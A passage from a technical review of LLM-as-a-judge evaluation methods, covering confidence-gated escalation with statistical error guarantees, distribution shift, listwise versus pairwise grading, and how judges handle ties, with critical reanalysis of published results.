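The logarithms don't change which pairs the judge escalates. A limit of 0.325 on s is the same as a threshold of 0.90 on the averaged confidence. The score can't distinguish a judge that contradicts itself from one that gives A 0.55 both times. It still outperformed Simulated Annotators with Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. Its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.600, and it used two calls per pair instead of five.

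SCOPE sets the threshold by a different rule, from a family of methods called conformal prediction. Each kept verdict adds α to a total if it matches the human label and subtracts 1 − α if it doesn't. The evaluator picks the loosest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1, which is the same as requiring (k + 1)/n ≤ α. With α at 0.10, 100 kept pairs may contain 9 errors, where the stepwise test allowed 5. In the invented example above, SCOPE would accept the threshold of 0.85, because 12/150 is 8%.

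The rule can be looser because its guarantee is weaker. It is designed to keep the error rate at or below α on average over possible calibration sets, but it does not limit how often a single set leads to a higher rate.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration pairs and the new pair is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. But the proof also assumes that the new pair is still interchangeable with the calibration pairs after the evaluator has fitted the threshold to the calibration pairs alone, and exchangeability doesn't justify that step.

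For example, suppose a judge errs on 20% of pairs at every level of uncertainty, so no threshold can bring its error rate down to 10%. The judge will still get all ten of the least uncertain calibration pairs right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and ten correct verdicts satisfy the rule. Whenever the evaluator accepts this judge's verdicts, 20% of them are wrong, so the average error rate over calibration sets is 20% too. The stepwise test can also accept a threshold that misses the target, but δ limits the probability that it does.

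This gap did little harm in SCOPE's experiments, which used 1,000 calibration pairs and judges with informative uncertainty. With α at 0.10, the average error over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Without abstention, it was between 12.0% and 26.9%. Because the averages with abstention were so close to the 10% limit, many individual splits may have exceeded it.

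| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

*Share of pairs SCOPE settled with a 10% error limit.*

Qwen2.5-32B was already right on 89.4% of RewardBench pairs once it judged them in both orders, so the gate had to remove only a few errors to reach 98.3%. The method also needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

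SCOPE's experiments left out human ties, so they provide little evidence about nearly equal candidates. Jung and colleagues included ties in one dataset, Auto-J. GPT-4-turbo agreed with humans on 63.2% of the Auto-J cases, and the cascade settled 42.6% of them when the target was 80% agreement with humans.

### Training the confidence to rank verdicts

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that agreement with humans doesn't always rise with confidence, even when the confidence estimates come from Simulated Annotators. They trained a small neural network to estimate confidence better. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many prompts, each with a different subset of one annotator's examples.

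The network trains on pairs of verdicts, one that humans agreed with and one that they didn't. It incurs a penalty unless it scores the first higher than the second by at least a margin γ. A wide margin separates the two kinds of verdict more clearly but is hard to achieve with noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts γ as it goes.

The network ranked verdicts better in every setting Jin and colleagues report. With Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, AUROC rose from 0.600 with Simulated Annotators to 0.681. However, with five annotators and five examples each, the method as described calls the judge 155 times per pair, once for every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. It also needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset.

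Jin and colleagues then used the learned confidence in the *Trust or Escalate* cascade with an 85% agreement target and δ = 0.10, so at least 90% of runs should have met the target.

| Dataset | First judge | Judge's own probability | Simulated Annotators | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Llama3-8B | 86.9% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B | 64.7% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
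| HH-RLHF | Llama3-8B | 0.0% | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama3-8B | 87.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | Llama3-8B | 74.9% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| TL;DR | Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

*Share of 1,000 runs that met the 85% target. Both cascades end with GPT-OSS-120B.*

The learned confidence did best in all eight rows but reached 90% in only two. Jin and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to confidence that ranks verdicts badly. That can't be the whole explanation, because with bad ranking the guarantee should still hold, only at lower coverage. The 0.0% on HH-RLHF with Llama3-8B is especially odd, since that cascade kept 58.6% of pairs. On random splits of one dataset, a threshold that passes the binomial test on one part shouldn't fail every time on the other. The experiments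 seem to have departed from the procedure, so I would trust the table's comparison of confidence measures more than its results on whether the guarantee holds.

### HyPAC: routing items to models or people

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes human labellers in the calculation. The method labels data instead of comparing candidates, but it uses a similar set of judges: a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person. It assigns each item to a judge by comparing the item's uncertainty score with two thresholds. The fast model labels items up to the lower threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the two, and the rest go straight to a person without passing through the reasoning model first.

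To set the thresholds, the evaluator has people label a random sample of the calibration items. Each labelled item is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection, so that the sample represents the full set. For every pair of thresholds on a grid, the evaluator estimates the error rate, adds a margin for sampling error, and rejects the pair if the total exceeds the limit. The evaluator then chooses the remaining pair that costs the least to use.

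Zeng and colleagues apply the error limit to all items and count human labels as free of error. If people label 40% of items, a 5% limit allows the models to get 8.3% of the remaining items wrong. *Trust or Escalate* would apply the 5% limit only to the items the models judge, which is stricter.

With a 5% limit on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC cut costs by 78.5% compared with having people label everything. The best combination of one model and people saved 70.9%, and the *Trust or Escalate* cascade saved 43.4%. Across five benchmarks, the second model added between 0.4 and 11.2 percentage points to the saving. These figures depend on the price of a human label, which Zeng and colleagues set equal to that of 32,768 tokens of model output. A different price would change the savings and possibly the ranking of the methods.

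The guarantee is also less reliable than the theorem implies. Its proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. It also uses the stepwise argument but tests the thresholds from the loosest down, so every unsafe pair has a chance to pass by luck. On MATH-500, the error averaged 4.00% over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.71 points. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, about 28% of runs exceeded the 5% limit, whereas the guarantee allows at most 5% of runs to do so. Chance variation in the test sets accounts for some of that spread.

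### Averages can hide bad groups

A guarantee of this kind limits the average error over accepted verdicts. Suppose a judge keeps 1,000 verdicts, 900 on easy pairs with a 5% error rate and 100 on hard pairs with a 50% error rate. It makes 95 errors in total, which is within a 10% limit, even though its verdicts on the hard pairs are no better than chance. If the hard pairs are the ones between the leading candidates, the evaluator can't reliably identify the winner even though the guarantee holds.

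The same applies to verdicts just above the threshold. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 50 pairs with 6 disagreements (12%). SCOPE would accept them because the more confident verdicts bring the average disagreement rate down. A threshold based on costs depends instead on whether each additional verdict is worth keeping, so the two approaches can differ even with perfect data.

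An evaluator can give each group its own threshold, but each group then needs its own labels. A 10% limit requires labels for at least 22 kept pairs per group if the judge makes no mistakes, and many more if it makes some. The lower-confidence-bound rule used in some replayed cascades similarly needs local labels.

All these methods also treat human labels as the truth. Noisy labels make a good judge look worse, and a bias that the judge and the labellers share, such as a preference for longer answers, isn't counted as an error.

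### When the workload changes

Exchangeability fails if the new comparisons differ systematically from the calibration set. A new kind of question, an updated judge, or a candidate tuned to score well with the judge can cause this.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this by splitting Chatbot Arena so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried, although coverage at the 85% target dropped from 63.2% to 55.4%. That is encouraging, but each half contained many chatbots, so the effects of unusual ones could average out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines reusing one human-labelled set for different models. Even moderate differences in how the judge errs on each model distorted the estimates of their accuracy, and comparisons between models were distorted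 more, which is a serious problem for an evaluation meant to rank them.

Larger shifts had worse effects in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had small language models choose from fixed options, and they set thresholds using the stepwise test with a 10% error limit. They then changed the subject matter, how often each answer was correct, or the options on offer. With the highest option probability as the confidence, the error exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. With a learned confidence, it did so in 3 to 5. Without a shift, at most about 3 such failures would be expected at a δ of 0.10.

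Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data don't cover. Monitoring can catch some of these shifts. When the mix of correct answers changed, detectors based on confidence missed it, but a simple check of how often the model chose each answer caught 95% to 99% of the changes. Even after detecting a shift, the evaluator needs fresh labels to restore the guarantee.

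### Strict limits and weak judges

A weak judge can satisfy a strict error limit by abstaining on almost everything. On MT-Bench with a 5% limit, SCOPE settled 1.8% of pairs with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% with Llama-3.1-70B, which would have left over 90% for people to review in either case. With a 25% limit, the same judges settled 99.1% and 100%.

Jung and colleagues saw the same pattern with Mistral-7B working alone. Even without the margin for chance, it settled only 5.6% of TL;DR pairs at a 90% target and none of the Chatbot Arena pairs at an 85% target. Saying that a judge "guarantees 90% agreement" is therefore not very informative without the coverage. At $1 per human review, raising coverage from 50% to 90% saves $400 per 1,000 comparisons.

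### From pairs to whole lists

Most of these guarantees apply to individual pairs, but the evaluator wants a ranking. If a judge with a 10% error rate settles all 28 pairs among eight candidates, it gets 2.8 wrong on average, and one error can change the winner.

Pairs from the same list also share answers, so their errors tend to occur together. If the judge overrates one answer in a list of eight, it may get all seven of that answer's comparisons wrong. The binomial bound treats pairs as independent, but 504 pairs from 18 such lists carry less information than 504 unrelated pairs. An evaluator who wants a valid guarantee for lists should sample and calibrate by whole lists.

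Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, do this for picking one winner from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They found that confidence predicts agreement with humans less well as the list grows. For each judge and dataset, they measured agreement at 20 thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement. With Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons for five candidates and 34% for twenty. Random ordering would give about 50%.

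In their solution, the evaluator first uses calibration data to find how long a shortlist must be to contain the human favourite with probability 1 − α. The judge then picks the top candidate in the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a tested threshold, and abstains otherwise. Within the shortlist, a stricter threshold lowered agreement in at most 7% of comparisons.

If both steps have a 10% error limit, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement on the winners the judge picks. This also requires that the shortlist be no more likely to miss the favourite when the judge is confident. The guarantee covers only the winner, not the order of the other candidates.

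## Experiments on grading a whole list at once

A listwise first stage has to order the candidates about as well as pairwise judging would and identify which parts of that order are uncertain. Researchers have tested the first requirement far more than the second.

### One call against 105

*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* reports the strongest result for a single pass. A language model ranked 15 antenna designs, described in a table, by how well they met a set of requirements, such as a flat response in one frequency band and strong suppression in another. It did this either in one listwise call or in 105 pairwise calls. The listwise ranking had a correlation of 0.864 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.854 for the pairwise ranking. The listwise call took 98 seconds instead of 42 minutes and cost less than a twentieth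 as much.

The small lead in accuracy means little. When the researchers shuffled the list five times, the correlation averaged 0.851, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The pairwise judge was also at a disadvantage, because its 105 calls covered each pair in only one order and left any position bias uncorrected. The paper generally uses "reference ranking" to mean a ranking that a language model made from the whole list. If that is also the case here, the reference would favour the listwise format. In a separate check against people, the rankings of three AI judges had average correlations of 0.80 to 0.83 with human rankings.

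The choice of candidates also helped. The paper calls its set "intentionally moderate and diagnostic". It was small enough for one prompt, and the researchers selected the designs to expose faulty specifications. Large differences between candidates are easier to see and dominate the rank correlation. For n candidates, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's positions in the two rankings. With 15 candidates, a ranking that swaps seven separate pairs of neighbours still has a correlation of 0.975. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the close pairs a gate would escalate were ranked correctly, or even that the right candidate came first.

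### Repeating the list and shuffling it

The antenna judge had numbers and explicit requirements. Listwise rankings were much less stable in *Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025), which used a vaguer criterion. Sato asked GPT-5 nano which variables in a dataset would be the most interesting predictors, such as whether humidity or carbon dioxide would be a more interesting sign that an office is occupied. Over 20 repeated rankings of five variables, two listwise rankings agreed on the order of about 81% of pairs on average, while two rankings built from pairwise verdicts agreed on 93%. With seven variables, the figures were 84% and 88%.

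These results measure stability, since there is no correct ranking of interestingness. They also compare a single listwise call with a ranking that pools many pairwise calls, and pooling alone makes a ranking more stable. A fairer comparison would pool several listwise calls too.

Huang and colleagues pooled lists in their experiments on PCFJudge, the shuffled listwise method described earlier. They used 300 questions from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, each with four answers, and measured how often the judge put the best answer first.

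| Listwise calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| 7, all in the same order | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| 3, in different orders | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| 5, in different orders | 88.7% | 87.7% |
| 7, in different orders | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| 21, as three runs of 7 orders | 91.3% | 89.7% |

The main result, a rise from 86.0% to 91.3% with GPT-5.4, took 21 calls per question. A single run of seven orders (7 calls) reached 89.3%, as did three orders. The gap between 7 and 21 calls is six questions, which could be chance. The evidence that 21 calls improve on one is stronger for GPT-5.4 than for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, the 21-call version corrected 21 wrong choices and made 5 correct ones wrong (p = 0.0025). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it corrected 17 and made 7 wrong (p = 0.064).

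Shuffling left most of the errors in place. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 86% chance of choosing correctly in each order, a majority vote over seven orders would be right 99% of the time. The actual figure was 89.3%, which implies that the judge tends to make the same mistakes whatever the order. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that their theoretical argument for pooling assumes independent errors.

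The extra calls also remove much of listwise judging's advantage in efficiency. With four answers, the judge reads 28 answers over seven listwise calls, compared with 24 over the 12 calls needed to judge all six pairs in both orders. With eight answers, seven listwise calls require half as much reading as full pairwise judging. The experiment didn't include pairwise judging of the same questions, so it can't show which method is more accurate relative to the computation it uses.

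An early version of PCFJudge resembled the first two stages of confidence-gated evaluation. It built a ranking from shuffled lists and then judged the most plausible winners again. In a test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, this did worse than using the shuffled lists alone. The second pass used the same model, so it may have repeated the same errors.

### Lists compared with scores and tournaments

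Averaging several separate scores is another way to use the budget. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared five formats on 232 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. Huang and Zhou chose papers from across the range of reviewer scores and gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, only the titles and abstracts.

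- Direct rating scores each paper alone, from 1 to 10.
- Anchor rating also shows the judge three similar papers with their human scores.
- Group rating scores five papers in one call.
- Elo rating compares random pairs and updates each paper's rating after every result, as in chess.
- A Swiss tournament pairs papers with similar records over eight rounds.

| Format | Calls per paper | Rank correlation with reviewers |
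|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.422 |
| Anchor | 1 | 0.369 |
| Group, three groupings averaged | 0.6 | 0.388 |
| Elo | 5 | 0.410 |
| Swiss | 4 | 0.080 |

Direct, Group and Elo performed similarly, although the number of calls they used varied eightfold. When Huang and Zhou gave direct rating the same five calls per paper as Elo and averaged the scores, its correlation was 0.482, compared with Elo's 0.410. Pairwise judging therefore isn't necessarily worth the extra calls, at least with random pairs and this judge.

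Averaging helped group rating too. The three random groupings had correlations of 0.278, 0.295 and 0.343 individually, and 0.388 when averaged. Five calls per paper would allow 25 groupings, but the study didn't test that many. Group rating also had position bias. Papers listed earlier got higher scores even when the order was random, with an average correlation of −0.279 between score and position.

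Direct rating's main weakness was ties. It used only five different scores, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest one, so it couldn't pick a top 20. It also scored nearly every paper above the acceptance threshold of 6, so it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. The gap came from how high the scores were rather than how they ranked the papers. In a larger test on 8,655 papers, Huang and Zhou reset each format's threshold so that it rejected the true share of papers. Direct rating then agreed with the reviewers' verdicts slightly better than Elo did, with about a quarter as many calls.

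The best format also depended on the judge. With GPT-oss-120B, group rating had a correlation of 0.338, compared with 0.194 for direct rating and 0.035 for Elo. With Llama 3.3 70B, no format exceeded 0.140. Both models received shorter prompts for every format except direct rating, and their groups weren't random, so this isn't a controlled comparison. An evaluator choosing a first stage should still test the formats with the judge they plan to use.

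### Good order, unreliable level

Huang and Zhou found out by accident how much a list's composition matters. They first formed the groups from a file sorted by human score, so each group contained five papers of nearly equal quality. The correlation with reviewers was 0.155, about half the correlation with single random groupings.

They attribute the drop to the difficulty of separating near-equals, but that can't be the whole reason. The correlation covered all 232 papers, and with sorted groups most of the differences in quality lay between groups. A judge that gave weak groups low scores and strong groups high ones would have done well without separating any near-equals. Instead, the judge in the experiment seems to have graded each paper relative to its neighbours. One group of papers that reviewers had rated between 1.0 and 1.4 received scores of 8, 6, 5, 7 and 8. The paper that got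 the 7 received 5, 4 and 5 in random groups. An evaluator who has to split candidates across several lists therefore can't safely compare scores from different lists unless the lists share some candidates.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, saw a similar pattern in workplace tasks. They compared AI judges with people experienced in the relevant occupation, who had rated AI responses from 1 to 9. The listwise version showed the judge all the responses to a task, usually five, along with a worked example that included human ratings. In six comparisons using the same model, switching from scoring each response separately to this version raised the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.043 to 0.110.

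Switching from pointwise to listwise grading changed several things at once, since the pointwise prompt also required dozens of other survey answers. In a more detailed test on Qwen3.5-9B, the listwise format and shorter questionnaire together accounted for 0.082 of the gain, and the worked example accounted for 0.028. The judge always saw the responses in the same order, so position could also have affected the results.

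Much of the benefit of grading a whole list at once may come from breaking ties. With a version of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers fine-tuned on worker ratings, accuracy on pairs rose from 59.6% with separate scores to 65.8% with lists, counting a tie as half right. Separate scores ordered 51% of the pairs that workers had distinguished, and lists ordered 91%. These figures imply that separate scores were right on about 69% of the pairs they ordered and lists on about 67%, so lists got more pairs right because they ordered more of them. The additional pairs are probably the closer ones, which a gate should be most likely to send to pairwise judging or human review.

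The same fine-tuned model became worse at measuring overall levels. The correlation between its average score for a task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096, and the correlation for a whole occupation fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Both declines recurred with new tasks and workers. The four comparisons using models without this fine-tuning showed no clear decline, so the decline isn't a general effect of listwise grading.

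Lyu and Thompson also tried a hybrid that takes its values from the separate scores and its order from the list. If A, B and C score 8, 6 and 7 separately and the list ranks them C, A, B, the hybrid gives C the 8, A the 7 and B the 6. The average stays at 7, so comparisons between tasks don't change. Across the six model comparisons, the hybrid kept between 9% and 54% of the list's gain in rank correlation. Ties probably account for part of the loss, because the hybrid can't separate two candidates with equal assigned values.

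For a single list, the hybrid adds nothing, since the listwise ranking already gives the order. It is useful when the evaluator also needs to know whether a candidate is good enough or how it compares with candidates from another list. It takes n + 1 calls for n candidates, and any harshness or leniency in the separate scores carries over into its results.

### From a list to a confidence for each pair

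An evaluator can get a confidence for each pair in a list in three ways. The simplest is the margin, the difference between the two items' scores. It requires only one call, but the scores have to reflect how much the items differ as well as their order. If the judge gives every list the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, neighbouring items are always one point apart, whether they are nearly identical or very different.

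The fine-tuned judge in Lyu and Thompson came close to doing this. Its own ranking explained 90% of the variation in scores within a list, compared with 69% when it scored responses separately. Rank always explains some of the variation, because higher-ranked responses have higher scores by definition, but the increase suggests that the gaps contained less information. Before choosing a margin as the threshold, an evaluator should check on labelled pairs that larger gaps go with fewer errors, as they did in *ReFigBench*. The nearest existing test of a margin as a trigger is the shortlist method for picking a single winner.

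The second method uses several shuffled passes. For each pair, the evaluator calculates the score gap in every pass, then looks at its average and how much it varies. Here are two invented pairs with the same average gap:

| Gap in each of seven passes | Average | Standard deviation | Passes that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B: 3, 2, −1, 4, 1, −2, 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| C minus D: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

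A margin threshold would treat the two pairs alike, while order variance would send A and B to the next judge first. Dividing the standard deviation by √7 gives a standard error of 0.8 for the first pair. If the passes were independent and the errors normal, more passes would have about a 6% chance of reversing the order of A and B, and practically no chance of reversing C and D. These estimates account only for variation between the judge's passes. If the judge consistently overrates C, more shuffling will make its ranking look more certain without correcting the error.

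A simple version needs only two calls, one with the list and one with the list reversed. Every candidate then appears once before and once after every other, so with eight candidates an evaluator can check all 28 pairs for changes in which candidate ranks higher. The middle candidates stay near the middle both times, so this won't detect a bias towards the ends of the list.

Variation in grades across different orderings of a list could plausibly trigger escalation, but no experiment here tests this. Huang and colleagues average out this variation. In a separate pairwise method, they do use disagreement between orders as a signal, but the method changes the original verdict only if a further check confirms the new winner.

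The third method uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to possible outputs before choosing one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applies this to judges that score each answer separately. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives B a 90% chance of 7 and a 10% chance of 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the usual method of comparing those scores produces a tie. But the averages are 7.4 and 6.9, and if the scores are independent, A beats B 46% of the time and never loses. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the better answer in 72% of those.

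When the judge ranks a list, it has a probability of naming each remaining candidate at each position. To compare two candidates, the evaluator divides the first candidate's probability by the sum of both probabilities, then averages the result over the positions up to the one where either candidate appears.

For example, suppose a judge has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for naming A, B and C first, and it names A. Its confidence that A beats B is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and its confidence that A beats C is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. For second place, its probabilities are 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C. Its confidence that B beats C is the average of 0.4/0.5 from first place and 0.7/1.0 from second place, or 0.75. After this single call, the evaluator can escalate A and B, the pair with the lowest confidence.

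Wang and colleagues tested this calculation with GPT-4o on three datasets. Using the probabilities hardly changed which candidate won, but it gave a lower squared error than treating every verdict as certain. On RM-Bench, a set of answers with subtle errors or differences in style, the error fell from 0.301 to 0.267.

That is an easy standard to meet, though. Listwise grading was right on 69.4% of RM-Bench pairs, so a judge that always reported 69.4% confidence would have had a squared error of 0.212. GPT-4o's listwise probabilities were therefore too confident on that dataset, and an evaluator would need to recalibrate them before using costs to set a threshold. The probabilities might still rank pairs well enough to decide which ones to escalate, but Wang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for them.

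The prompt can also weaken this signal. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring each answer separately, the average standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. The explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, so the final probabilities no longer reflect the alternatives. Asking for the list directly, without pairwise verdicts first, gave the most accurate listwise results but also the most position bias. Combining token probabilities with shuffled orders might therefore work better than either alone.

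Experiments have used token probabilities as triggers when judging pairs, in the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 and in SCOPE's Bidirectional Preference Entropy. Using them on lists is plausible but untested. Margins and order variance would be easy to test with the existing PCFJudge results. Each of the 300 questions has one best answer and three others, which gives 900 pairs with a known order. The seven shuffled passes contain the scores needed to calculate an AUROC for each signal.

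## Experiments on judging close pairs head to head

The second stage receives the pairs that the first stage couldn't separate. A pairwise judge's average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on these pairs, because benchmarks also contain easy ones. The evaluator needs to know how accurate the judge is on close pairs, and how much more accurate it is than the first stage's order.

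### Pairs that separate scores left tied

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* provides the most direct evidence. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% under the reference labels.

The study measures a judge's usefulness by its recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

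recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick)

Each quality is an average over all prompts. Suppose one prompt has four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so a judge can gain at most 0.1575. A judge that ties all four has to pick at random, so on average it recovers 0% of that gain. A judge that always picks the second-best answer recovers −27%, because it never picks the 0.90 answer, which a random pick gets a quarter of the time.

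GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0%. Their correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but most of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

GPT-5 then judged 7,000 pairs head to head, with a tie allowed.

| | Separate scores | Head to head |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
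| Accuracy when it chose a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with a tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs that the reference labels separated. These pairs most resemble those a second stage would receive. When judging them head to head, GPT-5 chose a winner on 97.9% and was right 78.5% of the time. It could tell most of these answers apart when it compared them directly, so the ties came mainly from its coarse scores.

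The overall figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs compare an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. Even if GPT-5 got all 500 right, its accuracy on the rest was about 79%. Recovery could be more inflated than accuracy, since those pairs have large differences in quality.

Judging separate pairs well doesn't guarantee a better pick from four answers. On 3,741 prompts, ranking answers by their pairwise wins raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, although hardly any prompt had verdicts on all six pairs. In two smaller tests that judged all six, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Pairwise ranking also used at least twice as many tokens in these tests. The conflict with the main experiment is unexplained. The two samples are small, and GPT-5's scores recovered almost four times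 as much in the 40-prompt test as in the main experiment, so the prompts or labels must have differed a good deal.

The study also tested whether a small margin identifies the prompts worth escalating. When a quarter of 500 prompts could go to a perfect judge, choosing them by margin captured 5% of the possible gain over choosing at random. The top score was tied on 99% of prompts, so the margin was almost always zero. Asking GPT-5 for a 95% interval around each score and escalating the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain.

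Instead of escalating close comparisons, a judge can score the answers again. Scoring every answer five times raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4% and took 20 calls per prompt. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt.

### Accuracy when the true difference is small

GPT-5's pairwise accuracy rose steadily with the difference in reference quality, from 66.3% on the smallest gaps to 94.1% on the largest. Even on the smallest gaps, it was about 16 points better than breaking ties at random. But if a listwise first stage had already put 60% of those pairs in the right order, pairwise judging would add only about 6 points. None of the experiments in this section took its close pairs from a listwise ranking, so they may overstate how much a second stage would improve one.

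An AI judge did much worse in *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Lo and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 compared molecules on solubility, inhibition of a drug-metabolising enzyme, and activity at a dopamine receptor. The correct order came from laboratory measurements. Opus 5.5 was near chance on molecules with similar values and was right only 65–66% of the time on those furthest apart. Even that accuracy was no better than what GPT-5, an older model, had achieved on its hardest pairs.

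The tasks probably explain most of this. A chatbot's answer contains much of what a judge needs to assess it, while predicting a laboratory result from a molecule's structure takes knowledge that the judge may not have. The pairs were also unusually hard. They came from simulated searches that, when choosing pairs for Opus 5.5 to judge, favoured those whose order was still uncertain after cheaper methods had ranked them. Opus 5.5 could be more accurate on ordinary pairs, but a second stage doesn't receive those.

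A head-to-head comparison can recover a distinction that coarse scoring hid, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. To find out whether coarse scoring or missing knowledge is the problem, an evaluator can label a sample of escalated pairs and compare the pairwise judge's accuracy on them with the first stage's.

### What a tie can mean

A judge may call a tie because the answers have no difference that people would recognise, or because it missed one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) separates these cases using pairs of answers that reach the same correct conclusion, one of them with citation-style formatting. In 100 "soft" pairs, the plain answer was slightly more specific. In 100 "moderate" pairs, the formatted answer omitted or weakened a step in its supporting evidence.

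Two annotators judged every pair. At least one called a tie on 96% of the soft pairs, while both preferred the plain answer on 91 of the 100 moderate pairs. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash then judged the same pairs, with instructions to ignore citations.

On the soft pairs, the three AI judges called ties 96% to 100% of the time, much like the annotators. On the moderate pairs, under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude called 42 ties and DeepSeek called 33. The annotators agreed with only 5 of each judge's ties, so Claude missed 37 differences that both annotators saw, and DeepSeek missed 28.

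A stronger judge is worth paying for only when the first judge has missed a real difference. If people see no difference either, any winner the stronger judge picks would be arbitrary.

A judge that misses a difference may not need to be replaced by a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues had each model rewrite both answers without citations, recording their conclusions and supporting evidence, and then compare the rewritten versions. The same three models now chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of moderate comparisons. The models explicitly noted missing evidence as they rewrote, so some of the judging took place in that step, and the procedure cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. Still, the result shows that the models could detect the differences.

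The instruction to ignore citations had caused many of the ties, but without it, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of pairs with identical content. The strictest version of the instruction removed that bias but also cut GPT-5.5's correct choices on the moderate pairs to 2%. An evaluator who tests a new prompt only on equivalent answers would miss such a drop, because a tie is the correct verdict on those pairs.

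A tie verdict alone doesn't show whether the two items are equally good or the judge missed a difference. People can judge a sample of the tied pairs, and if they usually agree on a winner, the judge is missing differences. On the moderate pairs, human judges confirmed only 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's.

Ties also matter in *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which has 654 pairs of web applications, each pair built from the same request. Experts called 109 of the pairs ties. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, matched the expert label on 70.3% of pairs when it compared the two applications directly and on 60.9% when it scored each one separately. People matched the expert label on 84.6%. Across all the models, comparing pairs directly raised agreement with the experts by more than 8 percentage points on average.

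Li and colleagues single out ties as especially hard for AI judges, but ties can explain at most 109 of GPT-4.1's 194 errors. Some of the other errors came from reading requests too literally. In one example, an AI judge rejected a grading row labelled "Presentation" because the request had called it "Demonstration". GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 60.6% when it saw only screenshots, without the code.

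### Choosing which verdicts to send to a person

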